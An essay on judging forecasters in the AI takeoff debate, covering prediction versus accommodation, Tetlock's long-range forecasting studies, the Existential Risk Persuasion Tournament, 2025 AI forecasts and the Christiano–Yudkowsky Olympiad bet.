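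Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober imagine two scientists, Penny and Annie, who end up with the same data. Penny proposes a theory after seeing only the first part and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie sees everything before she proposes hers. If Penny had overfitted the first part, she would probably have got the rest wrong, so her success is evidence that she didn't. We have no such evidence about Annie, because her theory wasn't tested on data she hadn't seen.

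The danger disappears if Penny and Annie propose the same theory, since it can't be overfitted in one case and sound in the other. It is also absent if we can check for overfitting directly. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a type of curve will predict new data:

score = ln P(data | best-fitting curve) − k,

where k is the number of quantities the theorist can adjust, and higher is better. Suppose a straight line, with two adjustable quantities, has a log probability of −20, and a wavy curve with nine has −16. The curve fits better but scores −25 against the line's −22, so we should expect the line to predict better. Once we have calculated both scores, it makes no difference who saw which data first. Hitchcock and Sober therefore suggest that accommodation is a poor method only when nothing guards against overfitting.

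Arguments about takeoff have almost no such guard, because nobody can count the adjustable quantities in a prose argument. In one of their 2021 conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed why humans had pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees. Ngo had at first found the human lead a fairly persuasive reason to expect a sudden jump in AI. He became less persuaded when he concluded that part of the cause was a sharp cultural shift that wouldn't recur in training an AI. Yudkowsky replied that other factors would be present in AI but not in humans, such as being able to run more and more of it. Both accounts fit what happened to our ancestors, but a good fit is easy to find with so few past cases and so many features to choose from.

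### Does it matter which came first?

John Maynard Keynes, who wrote on probability as well as economics, called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary" in 1921. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it, and that these grounds are what strengthen it, so a mere guess gains no support from being made first.

The philosopher Colin Howson attacked the more extreme claim that a theory gets no support from data its author used to build it. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and 620 are black. The hypothesis that between 59% and 65% of the tickets in the urn are black comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well. Predictivists can accept this. Maher, for one, says only that evidence counts for less when a theory was built to fit it.

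Worrall thinks that how well a fact supports a theory depends on whether it follows from the theory's central idea or only from details that somebody adjusted to fit it. Sodium light shining through two slits makes stripes, and a physicist who believes that light is a wave can use them to calculate the wavelength. The stripes support that wavelength only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave, because a different spacing would have given a different wavelength. The planets sometimes appear to move backwards, and this follows naturally from Copernicus's central idea, since the Earth is moving too and sometimes passes them. Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, needed extra circles to reproduce this motion. The backward motion therefore favours Copernicus, although astronomers had known about it long before him. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), Worrall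 denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first, and argues that Maher's account is a less well formulated version of his own.

Worrall's test is useful for takeoff, and it doesn't always favour Yudkowsky. In another of the 2021 conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky said he had "shifted a lot" because of AlphaZero and the wider success of deep learning (the training of large neural networks). If he changed his view to take account of those events, they support his present view much less than they would if his earlier view had implied them.

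The two camps are closer than Keynes's language suggests. Many philosophers now defend only weak predictivism, the view that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that matters, such as a reliable method or a theory that isn't overfitted. White considers this weaker claim uncontroversial. An expert who can examine the theory directly may be able to ignore when its author learned the facts, but outsiders usually can't examine it well enough, so the timing remains useful evidence for them.

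### Bensinger's defence of explaining the past

In his exchange with Jotto999, Bensinger accepted that written predictions deserve extra weight because they guard against hindsight bias and lying, but he objected to making it taboo to base conclusions on anything else. He argued that if people trusted only predictions registered in advance, a lifetime of knowledge would be useless on new questions. In his view, nearly all thinking is asking how a claim fits past experience, so people should practise doing this well. He also suspected that people like to discuss only objective results because it lets them avoid saying that some individuals have better judgement than others.

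Bensinger recommended asking what we would expect to see if a claim were false, and how well that alternative explains what we have seen. This is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule, and the rule doesn't depend on when the evidence arrived. Bensinger is right about the principle. Howson's urn is an example of it, as is most of history and geology.

However, people have to estimate those probabilities after learning what happened, and hindsight can distort their estimates. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a theorist would have given an event a 20% chance beforehand and a rival would have given it 10%. The event then favours the theorist's view by 2 to 1. But even an honest theorist may come to believe in hindsight that their view had implied a 60% chance, which would make the ratio 6 to 1. If this happens with five independent events, the theorist will believe that the evidence favours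 their view by nearly 8,000 to 1, when it favours it by only 32 to 1.

Zack M. Davis, commenting on Jotto999's post, gave an example from Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. Hanson had predicted that AI able to use CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense knowledge, would be feasible well before AI able to use ordinary human writing. Large language models showed this to be wrong. Davis thought people might reasonably cite such points when judging who did better in the debate, but he denied that judging afterwards whose worldview was "less surprised" amounts to a forecasting track record. In his view, explaining why events fit your theory better is not much harder than rationalizing the theory itself. Davis's example is stronger than most because Hanson had predicted the order of events in advance.

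Eli Tyre told Yudkowsky that he had missed the post's central claim, which, in Tyre's summary, was that implied predictions are "too hard to judge and too easy to hindsight bias about" to be strong evidence of foresight. Tyre took no side on whether they belong in a forecasting record. Douglas and Magnus's *State of the field* (2013) offers a sensible way to treat such cases. If it is hard to tell whether a scientist predicted a fact or accommodated it, we can presume accommodation and give the fact the smaller weight that accommodation deserves. By this rule, Yudkowsky's April 2022 question about the future Metaculus date would still count for something, but for less than if it were the "successful advance prediction" he called it.

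Researchers who test AI forecasters face the same problem, but they can partly control it. They often ask a language model about past events and grade the probability it gives. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) point out in *HINDCAST* that the model may have met the answer in its training data or may find it in later reports, in which case the test measures recall. They therefore choose a date before the outcome existed in either place and let the model read only Reddit posts written before then. They grade its forecast against the outcome and against that day's price on Polymarket, a betting site. People can't be made to forget AlphaGo, so the only comparable safeguard for them is to write the forecast down beforehand.

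### What Ngo asked for

In 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky what successful predictions people had made with expected utility theory. In this theory, an agent multiplies the value it places on each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and chooses the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky thinks any powerful mind must work roughly like this, and the idea is central to his expectation that advanced AI will be catastrophic.

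Yudkowsky answered that this "doesn't tend to happen a lot", because people had already reached the theory's predictions by common sense. He compared the theory with evolutionary psychology, which implies that people will enjoy sex. That prediction impresses nobody because everyone already knew it, but creatures that evolution had not shaped might just as easily have enjoyed rolling down hills. He offered some similarly familiar predictions, such as that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops someone from making money, they will look for a way around it.

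Ngo replied that any theory can fit what we already know. Yudkowsky rightly objected that this isn't true of every theory if people derive its consequences correctly. Ngo answered that whether Yudkowsky had done so was "the very point at hand". He added that people have often greatly overestimated how strongly past data support an elegant theory, and that testable predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this.

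Ngo's argument is stronger here. Hardly anyone doubts that people want some things more than others. The doubtful step is inferring from this what a future AI will do, and facts that everybody accepts can't show whether Yudkowsky makes such inferences reliably. He has described making a mistake of this kind. In 2008 he argued that AI could advance rapidly by improving itself, but overlooked that it might first advance rapidly simply because developers used far more computing power. Such an error, which he called "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter", can make a forecast fail without discrediting the theory behind it.

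Yudkowsky treated the lack of advance predictions as a weakness. He said he would love to have a theory with detailed, confirmed predictions, but that there are only two major examples of general intelligence at work, natural selection and human beings, and both are already familiar. He argued that people who refuse to reason from them will rely on some unstated theory instead. He said he allowed for the weakness by lowering his confidence and staying alert for a "miracle", an unexpected development that might save humanity. He would have made no such allowance with a theory as well tested as thermodynamics. The size of the allowance is hard to tell. Earlier in the conversation he had put the chance of a miracle saving humanity below 10%, but he said much of that low estimate reflected how unprepared people were to take advantage of one.

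One reader of the exchange showed that the theory can produce new predictions. If bacteria use their resources efficiently, we should be able to assign a value to each chemical in a cell such that the cell suppresses any reaction that turns more valuable chemicals into less valuable ones. The reader knew of no results on whether this is true. An apparent exception might only mean that the reaction did something useful that biologists hadn't noticed, but if they looked and found no such benefit, the reader would count that heavily against the theory. If the prediction held, it would show that the theory describes bacteria, but that would still be far from showing that it applies to AGI.

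In the later conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between about 2008 and 2015 of what AI would be able to do before AGI. "Not especially that come to mind," Yudkowsky replied, adding that on his model he wasn't supposed to know such things without "a rare flash of predictability". Yet three minutes earlier, he had counted GPT-3 in favour of Amodei's view because Amodei seemed to have "made something like an advance prediction about it".

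## Does accuracy on short-range questions carry over to long-range ones?

Bensinger thought nobody could learn much about who reasons well on AGI from a hundred benchmark forecasts. Jotto999 had already answered a version of this objection in the original post. People who are well calibrated on questions about AI three years ahead may do no better than chance on questions thirty years ahead, and the same may be true of people who are poorly calibrated. But if some people beat chance at thirty years, Jotto999 argued, they are more likely to come from the calibrated group, while the uncalibrated group could easily do worse than chance.

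Forecasters can easily do worse than chance. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who always answers 95% and is right half the time gets 0.45.

The argument works even if accuracy on short-range questions is only weakly linked to accuracy on long-range ones. Suppose one person in ten has any skill at thirty-year questions, and 60% of those people are calibrated at three years, compared with 40% of everyone else. A calibrated person then has a 14% chance of having long-range skill, which is twice the 7% chance for an uncalibrated person but still means they probably don't have it.

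Jotto999 preferred calibrated forecasters' estimates of extinction risk, but elsewhere in the thread a commenter called MondSemmel asked what it would mean to be well calibrated about extinction. Nobody would be left to work out the Brier scores if it happened, so anyone looking back will find that it hasn't, however high the risk was. Forecasters are also worse at probabilities below 1% or above 99%, and at distant events. MondSemmel would have accepted Jotto999's argument if it were about share prices, where calibrated forecasters could show that they made more money than Yudkowsky.

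These are good reasons to think that nobody can score forecasts of extinction, but they don't show that calibrated forecasters are worse at making them than other people. Anyone who rejects calibration as a guide also still needs another. Forecasts of takeoff are easier to score than forecasts of extinction, at least if takeoff is slow, because many people would still be alive to score them.

Few old long-range forecasts are usable for the obvious test, which is to compare forecasters' accuracy on long-range questions with their accuracy on short-range ones. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that old forecasts were often too vague to grade, and that even precise ones can depend on figures that nobody reliably collects any more.

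### Political experts and superforecasters

Jotto999's scepticism about experts comes from Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which he asked 284 professional commentators and advisers for probabilities of political and economic events in the late twentieth century. Most of his questions came due after one, three or five years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues summarise the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). Experts had difficulty beating people from other fields who made forecasts about the experts' subject. On changes of leader or policy and on economic indicators, they also had trouble beating a simple rule that assumes events will be as frequent as in the past.

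Accuracy fell as the events became more distant, at a rate that varied with the region, period and subject. The study didn't show that experts did no better than chimps throwing darts, though reviewers often reported that it did. It also didn't show that forecasting beyond five years is futile, because its main results covered only the first five years.

The study weakens the case for accepting professional standing in place of a track record. But a track record is a better guide only if accuracy lasts, and the best evidence on this comes from the Good Judgment Project. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner put the correlation between people's accuracy in one year and the next at about 0.65. At that correlation, someone who finishes two standard deviations above average one year can expect to finish about 1.3 above average the next. About 70% of superforecasters stayed in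 the top 2% from one year to the next, compared with the 2% or so expected from luck alone. The organisers also put superforecasters in teams with one another, which may explain part of this persistence.

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that superforecasters are about 1.5% of a group of volunteers, and that their pooled forecasts had a Brier score a quarter lower than those of regular participants. The paper also warns that tournament questions are much tidier than real problems.

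So forecasting skill is real and lasting, at least on well-defined questions that resolve within about a year. That isn't enough to support Jotto999's argument, which is about people who are accurate at one range and then face questions at ten times that range.

### Twenty-five years ahead

Tetlock had also put much longer-range questions to 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997. He and his colleagues scored the answers after the last came due in 2022. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes, including secessions. Four people in the first group and eleven in the second counted as proliferation experts because of their careers or publications, and nine in the second group counted as experts on borders. Everyone spent only about a minute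 on each country.

The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column is for a rule that uses the actual rate of such changes as its forecast for every case. Nobody could have known that rate beforehand.

| Questions | Years ahead | Experts | Non-experts | True base rate for every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
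| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The proliferation experts did better than the non-experts at every range. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years, while the non-experts gave 52%. When the experts gave an event a probability above 50%, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts. On borders, expertise made no significant difference.

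*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators by Tetlock and colleagues, uses another measure: the chance that a case where the event happened had received a higher probability than a case where it didn't. Tossing a coin would score 50%. On proliferation, experts scored 98% at 5 years and 97% at 25, while non-experts dropped from 93% to 89%. On borders, both groups dropped from about 86% to 75%.

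This gives Jotto999 some support. Where experts had an advantage at 5 years, they still had it at 25, and accuracy fell faster on the subject where they had never had one. But the comparison is between groups, so it doesn't show whether the individuals who did best at 5 years also did best at 25. The ranges also overlap. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so anyone who gave that a high probability in 1997 got credit for the same event at 5, 10 and 25 years.

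The evidence is thin in other ways too. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea crossed the nuclear threshold in the whole period, and Tetlock and colleagues say they chose fairly easy questions to give forecasters a reasonable chance. The questions covered slow-moving matters on which the present gives many clues, whereas takeoff may move faster and offer fewer.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested why expertise helped in predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes in borders. A country needs certain technology and certain motives to build a bomb, and specialists can learn what these are. Borders change for all sorts of local reasons, so knowing a lot about Canada is little help in predicting Eritrea's borders. Treisman thinks expertise is most useful where causes are regular, but not so regular that everyone can see them. Both sides in the takeoff dispute would like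 AI to be such a subject. However, proliferation experts had several real cases to learn from, while nobody has yet observed an AI takeoff.

Another commentator, Etel Solingen, suspected that the non-experts had reasoned from one general theory, that states can't rely on allies and will therefore want their own bomb. The forecasts fit this fairly well. Non-experts gave Saudi Arabia a 14% chance and Taiwan 7% over 25 years, while the experts, who paid more attention to sanctions and domestic politics, gave 6% and 1%. Tetlock calls people who apply one big idea to everything hedgehogs and people who combine many smaller ones foxes, and here the foxes seem to have done better. This is a mild reason to be wary of confident forecasts about AI derived from a general theory of intelligence. But it comes from only a handful of countries, and there were exceptions, such as Iran, which the experts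 put at 52%, slightly higher than the non-experts did.

MondSemmel's point about extreme events gets more support from a question about nuclear war, which Tetlock put only to the 1997 group. Proliferation experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then rescored everyone as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007. In that case the experts, who had the better record on proliferation, would have done worse on the most important question they were asked, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against the others' 0.73 (lower is better).

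This doesn't mean the experts were wrong to say 5%. An outsider in 1997 who knew how good they were on proliferation would have been right to pay more attention to them. But he or she could still have been badly surprised, and could not have foreseen that from scores on the ordinary questions. For longer periods, the choice of whom to trust made little difference because the two groups gave similar forecasts. Experts put the chance of nuclear use at 29% within 50 years and 40% within 100, and non-experts put it at 30% and 42%.

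Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether people's forecasts for different periods were consistent, a test that doesn't require waiting for the outcomes. If the risk is the same every year, someone who gives 20% for the first 5 years should give 36% for 10 years and 67% for 25. Most people who began at 10% or more raised their later figures too little. The proliferation experts came closest to the constant-risk formula and were also the most accurate. An outsider could ask someone forecasting takeoff for probabilities over several periods. However, the yearly chance of takeoff is unlikely to be constant, and consistent figures can still all be wrong.

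### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Jotto999's argument was about AI, and the closest thing to a test of it is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute, to which Tetlock belongs, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants worked through four stages and could earn rewards both for accuracy and for explanations that helped others become more accurate.

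The experts and superforecasters disagreed a great deal about the long run. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, as the institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The gap was widest on AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much, despite four months of argument.

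The experts weren't a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes such risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end. One reader of the results suspected that the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The disagreement may therefore partly reflect who took part.

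By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

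Individuals in the tournament nevertheless failed to beat two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. This weakens the case for treating superforecasters as the standard everyone else must meet. It also means that anyone who wants credit for expecting trends to break has to beat a rule that is easy to apply and surprisingly accurate.

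AI was an exception to the general pattern of slow change. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the subject of Yudkowsky and Christiano's bet.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
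| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more than the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so together they may provide little more evidence than a single question, for which the typical ratio is about 3 to 1.

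The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

In both fields, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, so they looked perceptive where change was fast and naive where it was slow. The AI experts may well have understood their subject better, but we would see the same results if people who work on a technology simply tended to expect a lot from it. That tendency would not help predict which technologies will take off.

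### What a correlation near zero shows

The institute also checked whether the people who had been more accurate on the 38 questions gave different estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The institute compared people's short-range accuracy with their long-range beliefs, and nobody will know for decades how accurate those beliefs are. The tournament therefore doesn't show whether short-range skill carries over to long-range questions.

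Suppose, for example, that the true chance of some catastrophe is 5%. Every accurate short-range forecaster says 5%, while half of the inaccurate ones say 1% and half say 9%. Short-range accuracy then perfectly predicts who is right about the catastrophe. But both groups average 5%, so short-range accuracy has zero correlation with the probability a forecaster gives. The only sign that short-range accuracy carries over would be that the accurate forecasters agree more closely with one another.

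The measurement is also noisy. Even if everybody took part in the comparison, chance alone could easily produce a correlation anywhere between −0.15 and +0.15 among 169 people. Then there is the problem that 38 questions give only a rough measure of anyone's skill, especially when many of them concern events that almost everybody expected not to happen. By a standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

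where reliability is the share of the differences in people's scores that comes from lasting differences in skill and not from luck. If that share were 30%, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and belief would appear as about 0.14, which the tournament could easily have missed. It probably would have noticed a strong link.

In this tournament, people who gave low estimates of long-run risk were not noticeably better or worse forecasters than people who gave high ones, so an outsider can't yet settle the argument about that risk by asking who has the better record. The superforecasters' record is not enough to conclude that their low estimates are probably right, and the more worried forecasters can't claim greater accuracy either. This is consistent with Jotto999's argument, which is only that calibrated people have the better chance of being right. But that argument doesn't help in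 choosing between two calibrated people who disagree, which is roughly the situation in the tournament.

Researchers have tried to find a substitute for long-run outcomes when judging forecasters. The institute asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and those who were best at this gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. Their accuracy could reflect good judgement, but it could also mean that people with ordinary views find it easier to guess what others think. In that case, the measure would count against contrarians whether or not they were right.

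The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. The institute will then be able to check whether the participants who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over five to eight, which should be the first direct test of Jotto999's idea on this group. The institute plans to repeat the exercise for 2050.

The 2030 questions may reveal less about AI risk itself. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%, so the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't. On many other questions the two sides expect the same thing. A reader of the institute's announcement quotes a passage saying that the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well about 45 shorter-run indicators. Their outcomes will therefore hardly count for or against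 either side.

The institute tried to do better in a smaller follow-up project with 22 people. A group worried about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. This is close to what Christiano had asked Yudkowsky for. It also avoids much of the problem of transfer, because the participants say in advance which short-range results they think bear on the long-range question.

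### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025

A more recent survey covers only AI. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI (a research group that tracks the field) and two other organisations reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most participants came to the survey through social media and a newsletter. They were fairly junior, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

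Their median forecasts of benchmark scores were good. They expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 62% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, and the result was 82%. They did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

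People who expected such machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, though the later group did slightly better, by a margin that wasn't statistically significant. As in the XPT, people with very different long-range views had similar accuracy on short-range questions.

Epoch AI suggests one reason short-range accuracy may not carry over to long-range questions. Someone may expect AGI to take a long time without expecting benchmark scores to rise slowly, because they think high scores mean less than other people suppose. The disagreement between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, is largely about what high scores mean. Being good at predicting the scores doesn't make either of them right about that. This obstacle is more specific than distance in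 time and would remain even if the AGI question were only two years off.

The survey covers a single year, so it can't show whether the same people stay accurate on AI questions from one year to the next. Its organisers are running another for 2026, which will allow that comparison if enough participants return. For now, the only evidence is individual cases. After an earlier general contest, a blogger singled out Peter Wildeford as someone who might have real forecasting skill, and he came 14th of the 421 in this survey. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report on AGI timelines Yudkowsky considers worse than no forecast, came third.

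Cotra's result is a good reason to take her AI forecasts seriously, though a place near the top in one year always owes something to luck. It doesn't show that the 2020 report was right, because the report tried to answer a much longer-range question by a particular method. Yudkowsky's defenders can't dismiss her result just because the questions were short-range, unless they are equally willing to dismiss his own successes in predicting developments in narrow AI.

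### When a success is a bad sign

Accuracy on one kind of question can even go with inaccuracy on another. Denrell and Fang found this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* among people who had correctly predicted extreme events. The reckless forecaster in the earlier example guessed at random, but overreacting to real signals, as NYU Stern describes, is enough to produce the same pattern.

Suppose two economists read the same survey of businesses every quarter. The survey helps predict how far inflation will depart from normal, but half of the variation in its readings is noise, so the best forecast is half the departure it indicates. The careful economist forecasts that half, and the excitable one forecasts the full departure. The excitable economist's average squared error is twice as large.

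Now call a rise in inflation extreme if it is at least two standard deviations above normal, which happens in about 2% of quarters. If everything follows the usual bell curve, the two economists do as follows:

| | Careful | Excitable |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters in which they forecast an extreme rise | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| Quarters in which they forecast one and it happens | 0.14% | 1.45% |
| Share of their extreme forecasts that come true | 61% | 18% |

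The excitable economist correctly predicts an extreme rise ten times as often as the careful economist does. So a newspaper looking for someone who predicted the last great inflation will usually find the excitable economist, even though he is the worse forecaster.

A successful contrarian can still be a good forecaster. The careful economist also forecasts an extreme rise occasionally, and deserves more trust when that happens. But telling the two economists apart takes many quarters of forecasts, and an outsider looking at a single dramatic forecast about AI has no comparable record to check.

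People who discuss AI still judge one another by dramatic events. Those who expected a lot from deep learning can point to AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the Olympiad gold medal. Someone who understood the subject unusually well would be likely to have these successes, but so would someone who was always inclined to expect sudden leaps.

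## What have bets and past forecasts shown in the dispute over AI takeoff?

A bet makes both people state their odds before the event, so neither can claim afterwards to have been surer than they were. In November 2021 Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on any topic Yudkowsky chose related to AI, science or technology. They talked for many hours and agreed on one bet.

### Why there was only one bet

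Yudkowsky explained this by saying that both of them would forecast the next few years by extending current trends. Christiano thought they seldom found out whether their forecasts differed, because Yudkowsky rarely gave probabilities for anything measurable. When Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be especially surprised if machine translation or romantic chatbots suddenly reached new markets, Christiano answered that they needed far more precision than that. He guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and would grow closer to twofold than tenfold annually. He also said he would be fairly surprised if romantic chatbots earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky's impression was that the chatbots would reach their figure first. They disagreed here about something anyone could check, but neither gave a probability.

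They also cared about different things. Yudkowsky, for example, had never tried to become an expert on how much money goes into chipmakers. He said he was rarely more than 75% sure of any non-obvious claim about the future, and he wanted to start with small predictions. Christiano wasn't sure betting was a good use of their time. He admitted he had found Yudkowsky's reading of his essay condescending and had wanted a nice way to show who was right.

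The bets that would have tested takeoff most directly offered Yudkowsky little useful payout. In the comments on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky named some events that he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ends and a developer spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model. Christiano didn't expect the $10 trillion model before the dangerous period either, but he was happy to bet on growth. He could collect if output grew quickly for four years. Yudkowsky would win only once the world seemed too close to ending for four such years to happen first, for instance if output rose 50% in one year after rising less than 10% the year before. He would then have very little time to spend the money, and without such a catastrophe he could hardly win before 2045.

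### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano did make a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for school pupils. Someone in their discussion mentioned that Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. Yudkowsky thought that was far too low, doubled it, and said his own probability was at least 16%. Christiano, who had been at the Olympiad in 2008, at first thought AI couldn't win gold by 2025. After looking up old problems and medal thresholds, he settled on 8% for gold and 4% for solving the hardest problem. He invited Yudkowsky to give a probability above 16%, which would earn him more credit if he turned out to be right. Yudkowsky didn't, and Christiano treated the figure as exactly 16%.

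If AI won gold, the odds that Yudkowsky's forecast was the better one would double, because 16/8 = 2. A doubling of the odds is one bit of evidence. If AI didn't win, the odds would move towards Christiano by a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. So Yudkowsky stood to gain eight times as much as he could lose, but he was also much more likely to lose. Even if his 16% was exactly right, his expected gain was only

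0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits.

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes 4.3 bits of evidence, so on average the two of them would have needed nearly 90 independent bets like this one.

Christiano first suggested that someone who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight if he won their bet. A commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more sensible, since neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano agreed that his suggestion was unreasonable as a recommendation and moved it to a footnote.

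It is unclear whether Christiano or Yudkowsky was the contrarian. Metaculus users agreed with Christiano, as did the experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later in 2022. But one commenter on the bet believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, and another gave 30%. Christiano said this made him uneasy because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual view.

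He also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. The last column of the table follows from his other figures, because his probabilities after the two possible results, weighted by 8% and 92%, must average to his original probability. "Transformative AI" here means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

| Christiano's probability in 2022 | Before the result | If AI won gold | If it didn't |
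|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 24% |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28% |

The second row implies that he thought a gold medal was 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in any other. He reasoned that an early win would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than the slow, smooth growth of machine learning does. But he also gave reasons not to conclude much from the bet. He had never worked on automated theorem proving, the field had attracted little money, and it had almost no past trend to extrapolate. A surprise there would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded, heavily funded fields, which is what his view of takeoff is about.

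### How they settled it

Shortly before the July 2025 contest, Christiano explained on a prediction market's page about the bet what it would take for him to concede. According to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a copy of that page, he required a credible public announcement that an AI had fully solved enough of the 2025 problems for gold. The AI could spend no more than four and a half hours on each day's problems, and the company had to choose its system before seeing them. He would accept the company's own grading if it looked defensible. The deadline was still ambiguous because Yudkowsky had spoken in 2021 of the ability existing "by end of 2025", which might have given developers five more months with the same problems. Christiano said he would have given the version with the later deadline about a 10% chance. Traders at the time put the chance of gold at 45%.

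That month OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems. Both scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. The Olympiad's president confirmed DeepMind's score, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's answers. The market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the result. Neither system solved the sixth and hardest problem, so the event to which Christiano had given a 4% chance didn't happen. Yudkowsky had never given a probability for that event.

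Christiano had already explained why his forecast looked poor. He thought people tend to overestimate how hard tasks in their own field are, and Yudkowsky had naturally picked the forecast he most disagreed with. Christiano may also have revised his much lower initial probabilities too little because he wanted to be consistent. But his main explanation was that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had imagined that a traditional theorem-proving program might win in a year with easy problems, and thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems.

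The medal was a smaller advance than it might seem. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The systems solved five problems, all rated 25 or lower, but not the sixth, which was rated 50, a level that only two other Olympiad problems had reached since 2000. AI had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring, and a specialised DeepMind system had solved one rated 40 in 2024, when it scored 28 points with more time than the contest allows. Epoch AI concluded that the new models' real advance was in reliability, because they wrote five complete proofs with a single submission for each.

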